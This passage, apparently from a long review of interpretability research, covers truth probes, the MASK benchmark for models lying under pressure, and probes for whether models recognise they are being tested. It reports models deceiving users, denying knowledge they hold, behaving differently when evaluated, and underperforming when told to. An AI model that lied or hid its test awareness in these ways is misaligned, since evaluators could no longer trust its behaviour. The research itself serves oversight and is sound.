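| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
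| Facts plus demands for wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers share a prompt, so much of its first score came from the difference between prompts. All the earlier probes in the table fail the compliance test, because they tend to score the wrong answer in the correct brackets as more truthful.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. Its perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the character test is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. The three tests probably don't cover every proxy. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe nearly passed all three but scored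 0.171 when both answers shared a prompt.

### Asking the model without pressure

One proposed fix is to label a model's belief using its own answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first give a model a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, and inconsistent ones count as "no belief". The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. An honest mistake no longer counts as a lie, because the comparison does not use the true answer.

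Researchers can also use the benchmark to test steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B along directions for honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. The directions came from other scenarios, so the increase is good evidence that they affect honest behaviour more generally. The gains were smaller on less familiar scenarios, such as requests for statistics.

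The labels have some noise. Ren and colleagues use a language model to interpret the answers, and its final labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4 percent of 150 checked examples. A more serious weakness is that they elicit the model's belief in a different conversation from the one being labeled. They avoid prompts that claim to present new evidence, because these could change what the model believes. But Yang and Jia's models gave wrong answers without any pressure to lie and contradicted them when asked separately. A model's answer in a neutral setting can therefore differ from the state that governs its answer in the original conversation.

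*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a belief as whatever a three-class truth probe predicts. Under this definition, the probe's prediction settles what the model believes about each statement. The probe therefore cannot be wrong about the model's beliefs, so researchers need other evidence to check whether "belief" is the right name for what it predicts.

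Unpressured questions also fail to reveal a model's belief if the model conceals it without being pressured. Cooney and colleagues' gender model is trained to deny knowing the user's gender whenever someone asks. MASK's neutral questions would elicit the same denial, so MASK would record it as the model's belief and count the lie as an honest answer.

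## Probes for whether a language model is being tested

A language model can only infer from the text whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Four lettered answer options suggest a benchmark, although a student may have pasted in the question. Researchers train probes to predict the label "test" because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

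How a prompt frames the situation does affect a model's behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0 percent of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, but to 12.2 percent when they were told that the situation was real, so recognising a test cannot explain the drop.

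Asking a model whether it is being tested raises the subject, and its written reasoning may not mention a test it has recognized. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for version 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for version 4.5. A working probe could detect that a model recognizes a test without anyone asking the model.

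### Training on contrasting prompts

The standard method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025), which pairs questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" with the answers "yes" and "no". As in the simplest truth probes, the probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of answers. A new prompt's score is the average position of its tokens' activations along that direction.

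Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B with 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use). Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. In three of four sets of deception tests, the probe also classified most prompts as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model represents such tests as artificial.

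Their steering results were weaker. They told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5 percent of the loss, while a sentence in the prompt suggesting that the model was deployed recovered 83 percent.

Length and special characters are also weak baselines, because tests differ from chats in layout, vocabulary and topic, and a probe could be detecting any of these.

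### Deployment prompts in benchmark format

Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026) separated a prompt's format from its origin. The test prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks with exam-style questions. The deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Devbunova matched the two sets for length and trained a logistic regression probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at each prompt's last token.

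Another language model then rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For casually worded tests, Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. Devbunova trained a second, "paired" probe on all four groups, so that each label appeared in both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

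| Prompts | Origin | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first lines | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe thus followed format almost perfectly. It almost never classified ShareGPT messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark layout, so formal language was not the cue. Answers that the rewriting model had accidentally filled in were not the cue either, since removing them raised the error on multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70 percent to about 94 percent.

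### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. The results show that the new labels can be decoded from the activations, but they are much weaker evidence that the model already distinguished tests from real use, because the labels still coincide with the source of the text.

All the deployment prompts, but none of the test prompts, began as ShareGPT messages. The paired probe was evaluated on a held-out fifth of the same collections, so it could have succeeded by recognising subjects that ShareGPT users ask about. The rewriting model may also have left traces in the benchmark-style deployment prompts, and the MuTual lines were shorter than the rest.

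The probe's perfect score on MuTual is the most suspicious result. The first line of a dialogue, without the reasoning question that made it part of a test, contains little evidence of testing. A model that inferred from the text whether it was being tested should often miss such lines. A probe that flags all of them has more likely learned what MuTual dialogues look like.

Prompts from new sources are more informative. AdvBench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests used in safety testing, but both probes classified every prompt from them as deployment. Either the paired probe had not learned a general concept of testing, or the model did not recognise these prompts as tests.

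Nayan and colleagues instead built probes from separate contrasting prompts and applied them to Devbunova's dataset without training on it. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.631 to 0.752. This suggests that some information carries over, but choosing the best of many layers inflates the result. Averaged over all layers, AUROC ranged from only 0.46 to 0.60.

A stronger check would be whether the probe transfers between cues. A probe trained on tests recognizable by their layout should also flag tests recognizable only by an implausible story. It should not flag a prompt for its layout or story when the rest of the prompt makes clear that the request is real.

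### Scores that depend on the experimenter's wording

Even with the format held fixed, the researcher has to choose the words that announce a test. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), Noël wrote six ways to frame a prompt as a test and six ways to frame it as deployment. Pairing each test framing with each deployment framing gave 36 contrasts, all of which used the same task text. Each contrast produced a direction, which Noël scored on the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used.

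The table shows three contrasts on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. All three use the same test framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. Each score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so 0.217 means an AUROC of 0.717 or 0.283.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
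| A model answering calls from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of tests, and one using the third would report the opposite. Of the 36 contrasts, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were largely reproducible when Noël split the scoring prompts in half and recalculated them.

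The directions also differed depending on the framings used to build them. Two directions built with the same framings but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different framings, the cosine averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then estimated how reliably such scores distinguish models. With k framings and n sets of scoring prompts, the reliability is

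Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × prompts)/n + σ²(rest)/(kn)]

Each σ² is a variance, and σ²(model × framing) is large when different framings rank the models differently. With one framing, the reliability for Qwen2.5 was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in scores. More scoring prompts could raise the reliability only to 0.021, whereas more framings could raise it to 0.541. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.80 would take about nine framings if models really differ as much as published scores imply. The figures vary by model family, but reliability with one framing was low in all three families that Noël tested.

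### A baseline without information about testing

A more basic problem with the 400 scoring prompts is that most of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choices" with tests and words such as "write" and "me" with deployment.

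This weakens another result from Nayan and colleagues. They trained a probe on prompts from this dataset and applied it to versions with instructions added before or after the original text. On these versions, the accuracy of one Gemma model's own answers fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. They concluded that the model's representation was robust to the rewriting. But most of the words that indicate the label were still in the prompts, so a probe that relied on vocabulary would also have kept working.

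To find out what a meaningless direction would score, Noël took an existing set of contrasting prompts and flipped a coin for each pair to decide which member counted as the test:

d = (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two members of pair i. Random signs largely cancel whatever the pairs have in common about testing, yet the resulting directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. The two groups of scoring prompts differ in so many ways that they separate somewhat along almost any direction, and the score comes from the best layer.

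*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), the source of the published scores, disputed an earlier claim by Chaudhary and colleagues that awareness of tests grows predictably with model size. It reported that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased in Gemma 2, and rose and fell irregularly in Qwen 2.5. It also found that the best layer for probing shifted from late in small models to early in large ones.

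Noël's reanalysis reached different verdicts on these claims:

- **The trend with size.** Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer. Noël did not have the data for the stricter coin-flip baseline, so the claim has passed only the weaker check.
- **The disagreement over its direction.** Both the positive and the negative trend lie within the range that the 36 contrasts produced.
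- **The best layer.** Resampling the scoring prompts moved it across 26 percent of the network in the median model and up to 83 percent. The data cannot show whether it shifts with size.
- **The largest Qwen model in the reanalysis.** Its score of 0.190 was below the coin-flip baseline, which was 0.220 or 0.203 depending on how the prompts were formatted.

### Larger models cite different cues

Models may also differ in what they take as evidence of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, September 2026) asked six models to decide whether prompts came from a test and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations. The table combines "task formatting" with "synthetic inputs", such as made-up names, and combines inferences about the prompt's purpose with recognition of a known benchmark.

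| Model | Format or artificial details | Purpose or known benchmark | Changed by editing the prompt | Changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% | 46.5% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% | 56.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

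The last two columns show how often an intervention changed the model's verdict from "test" to "deployment" on 200 prompts. Editing replaced test-like wording with details typical of real use. Steering changed the verdict more often in the larger models, which fits the idea that they rely less on a few surface features.

A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also calculated how much each token contributed to the verdict in the two Phi-3 models. The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and 45 percent in Phi-3 Medium. This supports a shift from relying on a few telltale tokens to using evidence spread across the prompt. However, "from format to context" is too strong a description of the data, because format and artificial details still made up most of the explanations in the largest models, and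 remembering a benchmark is different from working out why someone is asking.

### Comparing models

The same test-awareness score can mean different things for two models if the smaller one responds only to lettered options and the larger one also responds to the purpose of a request. Both may score equally well on benchmark questions. But if real requests are put into benchmark format, the smaller model will seem to get worse at recognizing tests, although it hasn't changed. The icy-floor robot had the same problem when it moved to a building with polished floors.

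Nayan and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency when they asked models directly. Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's dataset, where models can't infer the answer from the format. Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to test awareness across their models. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant, so a model's rank on one measure is of little use for predicting its rank on another.

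Stronger models do better when asked whether a transcript is a test, but the results still depend on the wording of the question and the transcripts used. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as test or deployment, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, because wording that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. Which model wrote a deployment transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variance in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every judge model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. If a dataset takes its tests from one model and its deployment transcripts from another, a probe could therefore score well by recognising which model wrote each transcript.

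### Recognition is a different label from origin

A probe that perfectly identifies whether a prompt comes from a test would not necessarily detect whether the model believes it is being tested, because the model may miss a real test or mistake a user's homework for one. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model based on Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

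The model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU but only 5.0 percent on HarmBench, though both are tests. It also added the symbol to 14.8 percent of its answers to real users' messages. When the prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate on MMLU fell to 0.1 percent, so the symbol does not depend only on format. If the symbol marks recognition, the model did not recognize 95 percent of the HarmBench prompts as tests, so the dataset label "test" does not indicate recognition for those prompts.

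Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol with ten probes built on the original model. When applied just before the model began its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, and the four built from contrasting prompts scored between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these four reached 0.931 on one dataset, but its prompts all began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

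Steering along that same direction still changed how often the model produced the symbol. On HarmBench, steering one way raised the rate from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2 percent. A direction can therefore influence a model's verdict while being nearly useless for reading it, perhaps because prompts differ along that direction mostly for other reasons. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would put probes built on the original model at a disadvantage.

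*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar split without training a model to use a symbol. In six models, probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probes' scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an answer mentioned being tested, mostly no better than the scores of random directions did. Steering towards "test" still increased such mentions in the models where it was tried.

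### Testing a probe for another label

The same problems arise with any label that describes a prompt's circumstances, such as the user's age or expertise. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model represents that a user is a doctor.

1. **List the cues in the text.** Doctors may use more abbreviations, write shorter messages, ask about different illnesses or state their profession. The website that supplied the messages is also a cue if it attracts mostly doctors. For age, the list might include slang and mentions of homework. No probe can separate identical messages from a doctor and a patient.

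2. **Break the link between cues and label.** The researcher could rewrite doctors' questions in everyday language and patients' questions in medical jargon. The same program should also rewrite the messages that keep their original style, so that traces of rewriting do not reveal the label. Each label needs several sources, and the test should use sources that were absent from training. Otherwise, the probe may learn to recognise a website, as Devbunova's paired probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT.

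3. **Compare the probe with the surface text.** A word-count classifier should train and test on exactly the same messages as the probe. If it does equally well, the result gives no reason to think that the model represents more than the words. For a direction built from contrasting prompts, the researcher should also run the coin-flip baseline, try about ten wordings and report the score for each.

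4. **Intervene.** The researcher can change one cue at a time and see whether the model's answer becomes more technical. Adding "I'm a cardiologist" to a plainly worded question tests a different route from adding jargon. The next step is to edit the activations along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of random directions and of related concepts, such as formality. The last comparison matters because effects can be unspecific. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, increased its awareness of tests about as much as steering with features for scheming. If a direction for formality makes the answers just as technical as the "doctor" direction does, the experiment has not shown that the model was using information about the user's profession.

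## Whether to name the object, the signal or the model's own concept

Suppose experiments have settled every fact about the icy-floor robot. It slows when its camera picks up shine, and it learned to do so because nine in ten shiny floors in training were icy. An analyst can still say that the activation behind the low speed means "ice", "slippery floor" or "shine". People who choose different names can agree on everything the robot does and disagree only about whether the activation counts as an error on a dry polished floor. Philosophers have argued over the same choice for decades, usually with a frog as the example.

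### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving at the right distance. This is usually a fly, but frogs also swallow lead pellets. The brain state that triggers the tongue might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it on the first two readings but not on the third, since the pellet is a small dark moving thing.

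If the frog's internal state simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that avoid this problem by appealing to function, usually understood as what natural selection favoured a trait for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because only pumping helped ancestral animals survive.

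The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that function cannot settle whether the frog represents its target as a fly or as a small dark moving thing. If the two always coincided in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so the heart was selected for pumping blood and not for the thumping sound it makes. But in the frog's case both properties played a causal role. Its ancestors caught prey because their eyes responded to small dark moving things, and they survived because the prey was nutritious.

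Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's brain state, here the one that catches prey. She asks what had to be true of the world when using the state helped ancestral frogs survive. Food had to be where the tongue landed, so the state means "frog food".

One objection is that this makes the content too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow would also have cancelled the benefit, so the state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan can exclude constant conditions such as gravity by counting only conditions that vary with the brain state, but infections and crows are not constant.

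Paul Pietroski raises a different objection with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see it. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and they may never have seen a snorf before. Millikan accepts the result. She points out that if animals could represent only what causes their perceptions, a tortoise could not think "food this way", because nutritional value is invisible.

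Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Selection can favour a visual system only for responses it can make, and a frog's eyes cannot detect nutrients. On her view, the frog's state therefore means "small, dark, moving", and the kimu's means "red". According to Mendelovici and Bourget's review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* (2019), she supports this with research on how toads process images of prey. That research explains how a toad's brain extracts visible features from retinal input, so the contents in its explanations must be ones the retina can supply.

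An obvious objection to Neander's theory is that it implies the frog makes no mistake about the pellet. The theory still allows other mistakes, since a frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander also has to explain why the frog's state does not mean "a certain pattern of light on the retina", since that pattern also causes the state. She answers that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

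Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a system with five states for five ranges of acceleration, two of which never occurred while selection was shaping the system. Neander works out what such unused states represent by assuming that similar states represent similar accelerations. But her theory also allows the system to stretch or compress those similarities, so several assignments fit the two unused states equally well. This problem matters more for trained networks, which constantly receive new inputs.

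In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts Neander's theory with one on which a state means whatever it has the function of varying with, whether or not that thing causes the state. "Food" could qualify as the meaning on this second theory, though it doesn't on Neander's. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses many attempts to answer Fodor and reports an apparent consensus that none is convincing.

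Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, doubts that the frog example can settle the question, because scientists have little use for an English translation of the frog's signals. Where they do use such translations, the choice depends on what they want to explain. Chickens call out when they see a bird of prey, but only if other chickens that might benefit are present. Animal behaviour researchers translate the call as "avian predator present" and leave out the audience. Allen concludes that different theories of content may suit different explanations.

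### The same choice for trained agents

Training plays the role of natural selection for an artificial agent. On Millikan's approach, we name what had to be true for the robot's slowing to earn reward, which is that the floor was slippery. On Neander's, we name what the robot's network can respond to, which is shine. For the Pong program with a rule about the opponent's height, Millikan's approach gives "the ball's height", because the rule earned points only when the opponent's height matched the ball's, while Neander's gives "the opponent's height".

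These questions are easier to answer for agents than for frogs, because engineers have the reward function and can search the training data. But even with the answers, the two names are not interchangeable. In CoinRun, the reward came from the coin, so Millikan's approach could justify saying that the agent's states represent the way to the coin. Anyone relying on that name would wrongly predict that the agent follows the coin when researchers move it, so Neander's approach is better for predicting behaviour in a changed environment. Millikan's is better for judging whether the agent's behaviour is an error, since running past the coin is a failure only relative to what training rewarded.

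### Neural codes and the experimenter's knowledge

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" a property of a stimulus when its firing varies with that property. Romain Brette criticized this usage in a 2019 article, "Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?" One of his arguments is that the relationship between firing and property holds only under certain experimental conditions, and the neuron's activity does not convey what those conditions are.

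Suppose a neuron fires 20 times for a bright vertical bar and 10 times for either a bright tilted bar or a dim vertical one. An experimenter who uses only bright bars finds that 10 spikes indicate "tilted", but this reading relies on knowing that the bar was bright. If the rest of the brain received only this neuron's 10 spikes, it could not distinguish a bright tilted bar from a dim vertical one. A probe for ice has the same weakness if an analyst fits it in one building. Reading shine as ice is correct only for someone who knows how many of that building's floors are polished.

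Brette also argued that a code helps only someone who already knows what it refers to. The experimenter can look at the bar, but the brain has to work out what is there from how its sensory signals relate to each other and to its own actions. *commentary on brette* also quotes the article's claim that the coding metaphor is "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain". Spikes act on other neurons whether or not they match an entry in the experimenter's table.

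The journal published Brette's article with replies from other researchers. In *Not just a bad metaphor*, Reeke (2019) went further than Brette, arguing that codes imply algorithms that ignore what the signals mean, whereas the brain only performs operations on signals that are already meaningful. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) made the milder claim that coding is an insufficient guide for building an AI that pursues goals in a changing world. Barack and Jaegle, by contrast, criticised Brette's analysis of the concept of coding. Brette replied in *Neural coding* (2019) that the metaphor rests on a "bureaucratic model of the brain".

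His criticism is strongest against claims that rest on decoding alone. Editing a network's activations addresses part of it, but the analyst's name for the edited direction still comes from outside the network.

### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used to test a truth probe, can produce thousands of features. That is far too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. A program collects the texts on which a feature is most active, and the language model describes what they have in common.

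Several descriptions usually fit the texts that activate a feature most strongly. If the top twenty are all news reports about floods, the feature might respond to floods, natural disasters, rising water or reports of damage. The labelling model has to pick one, and the twenty texts cannot show whether it picked correctly, much as Fodor's frog could not distinguish flies from small dark moving things in a habitat where the only such things were flies.

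New texts can separate the candidates, but the usual measure of accuracy may hide the result. Suppose the feature is active on 1,000 of a million new passages. Of these 1,000, 300 concern floods and the rest concern storms, fires and burst pipes. Another 300 passages about floods do not activate it. The label "floods" then covers 30 percent of the feature's activity, and the feature detects half the passages about floods. The label is still 99.9 percent accurate, because it makes only 1,000 wrong predictions, but the label "never active" would be just as accurate. An analyst should therefore report the share of the feature's activity that the label covers and the share of flood passages that the feature detects, and should include weakly activating texts in the test.

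Ignoring those texts means assuming that weak activity does not matter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* finds a similar assumption in the design of some sparse autoencoders, that a feature's activation is not typically both small and important. All sparse autoencoders are also based on the assumption that a network stores its concepts as directions, only a few of which are active at once. If a network does not work that way, a feature may have no correct short label, however well the labelling model writes.

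The right level of detail also depends on how people will use the label. "Natural disasters" may be good enough for someone browsing thousands of features, but someone who plans to switch the feature off needs to know that it also responds to burst pipes.

### Direct and indirect translation

A description in human terms can go wrong even when the machine has excellent information. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the problem formally. A person has a world-model (S, P, Ω, O). S contains the possible courses of events, P gives their probabilities, Ω contains the possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each course of events would produce. Given an observation ω, an ideal person answers a question q by working out what probably happened:

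HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The machine has its own world-model (S′, P′, Ω, O′), which may divide the world up differently. It might model bacteria, for example, where the person's model contains only "sick" and "healthy". A direct translation uses a map c from the machine's states to the person's:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

An indirect translation also starts from the machine's state, but it predicts what a person would observe and reports what the person would conclude:

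c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

If someone has hacked a camera to show a cat in an empty room, and the machine's model represents the hack, the direct translation is "the camera is hacked" and the indirect one is "there is a cat".

Suppose the robot that remembers slipping and a person receive the same video and foot-sensor readings, but the person's world-model treats the sensor readings as noise. When the foot slips on a matt floor, the robot's belief in ice is 64 percent. The person, judging only by the matt floor, puts the chance at 10 percent. Asked "Is there ice?", a direct translator answers yes and an indirect one answers no. They give the same answer for the other three combinations of shine and slipping, so they disagree on only 6.25 percent of the original floors.

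Training on human answers does not correct an indirect translator in those cases, because humans also answer no. It penalises the direct translator, which is correct in 64 percent of them. Labels from the simulator's log of ice would favour the direct translator, but people most want a translator for questions where they have no such log.

Removing the misleading cases from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because the two translators agree on everything that remains. Which one a network learns then depends on which is easier to learn. Both need most of the same parts, but the direct translator also needs the map c, while the indirect translator needs a model of how people interpret observations. Christiano thought the indirect translator might well be simpler, though he considered the argument far from solid.

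One possible remedy Christiano considered is to give people better instruments until predicting their observations becomes harder than translating directly. Another is to train the translator with a penalty for abrupt changes between similar cases. A perfect hack of the camera is similar to a slightly clumsy one that a person would notice, but the indirect translation is "there is a cat" for the first and "the camera is hacked" for the second. Applying the penalty would require a way to tell which of the machine's internal states are similar, and Christiano did not find one that worked.

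Mallen and colleagues' experiment with "quirky" models gives some grounds for hope, because probes often recovered the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers already knew the correct answers. The truth probes described earlier face Christiano's problem whenever people could be mistaken about the labels.

### Human words, the model's variables or new words

A direct translation would let people keep their own variables, which helps them act on explanations. Staff who are told about ice can put salt on it, but they could do little with a list of activations. Christiano also gave a reason to think that using human variables may lose little of importance, which is that an event people cannot describe is a problem only if it has consequences they can describe. For example, a person with no concept of bacteria would still care that Alice is sick.

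If we described the robot using only the variables it represents, we would say "it slows on shine". But "shine" is a human word and may fit the network's variable imperfectly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that the best explanation always depends on the concepts its reader already has. The paper calls a concept alien if a model relies on it but nobody could translate it into human terms. It treats the hope that such concepts are rare as a conjecture on which the whole field depends.

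A third option is to teach people the model's concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that familiar names encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

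They anticipate the objection that existing words are enough because people can always write a longer description. They accept that this may be possible but consider it impractical. Someone who had to describe a house instead of saying "house" would also struggle to express the idea of a houseboat.

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim describes an attempt to teach machine concepts. Her team searched for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, by looking for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They discarded the 96 percent of candidates that another program could not learn from examples, and filtered the rest for novelty.

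Four chess grandmasters solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them without any verbal explanation, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, some significantly, though none learned certain concepts. One concept involved giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a lasting advantage in position. Part of the improvement may be due to practice and, with so few players, to chance.

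### Asking a model what a new word means

Researchers can give a language model a new word for a concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. A typical training example asks a question, adds "Give me a ~ answer" with the new word in place of "~", and supplies an answer that has the desired property.

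Researchers trained new words for seven properties in the model Gemma-3-4B, then asked the model what each word meant, although training had included no definitions. To check the replies, they replaced each new word with the model's description of it and measured the effect on 100 new questions. In the table, 0 percent is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 percent matches the training examples.

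| Trained property | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Long descriptions often worked nearly as well as the new word, while single synonyms usually failed. A label can therefore miss most of what it is meant to describe even when it comes from the model itself. Short labels for sparse-autoencoder features may have the same problem, although learned words and features are different things.

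A high score does not prove that a description is accurate either. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or characters and to make spelling mistakes. Such replies are certainly wrong, which may be why the description scored above 100 percent, but that is not what "wrong answer" means. The model also did not write the long descriptions alone, since another model, Gemini, compiled them from the first model's replies to a questionnaire.

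Some synonyms worked for no reason a person would recognise. In an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An analyst who judged feature labels by whether they sounded sensible would reject "lack", although it predicts the models' behaviour.

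In most of these experiments, the researchers taught the model a human concept that they had chosen. One new word came closer to a machine's concept, because its training examples were answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28 percent when shown five examples instead. But people who can use the word still may not know what makes an answer probable under Gemini. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that researchers do not yet know when models can describe what a new word has taught them.

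### Matching the vocabulary to the purpose

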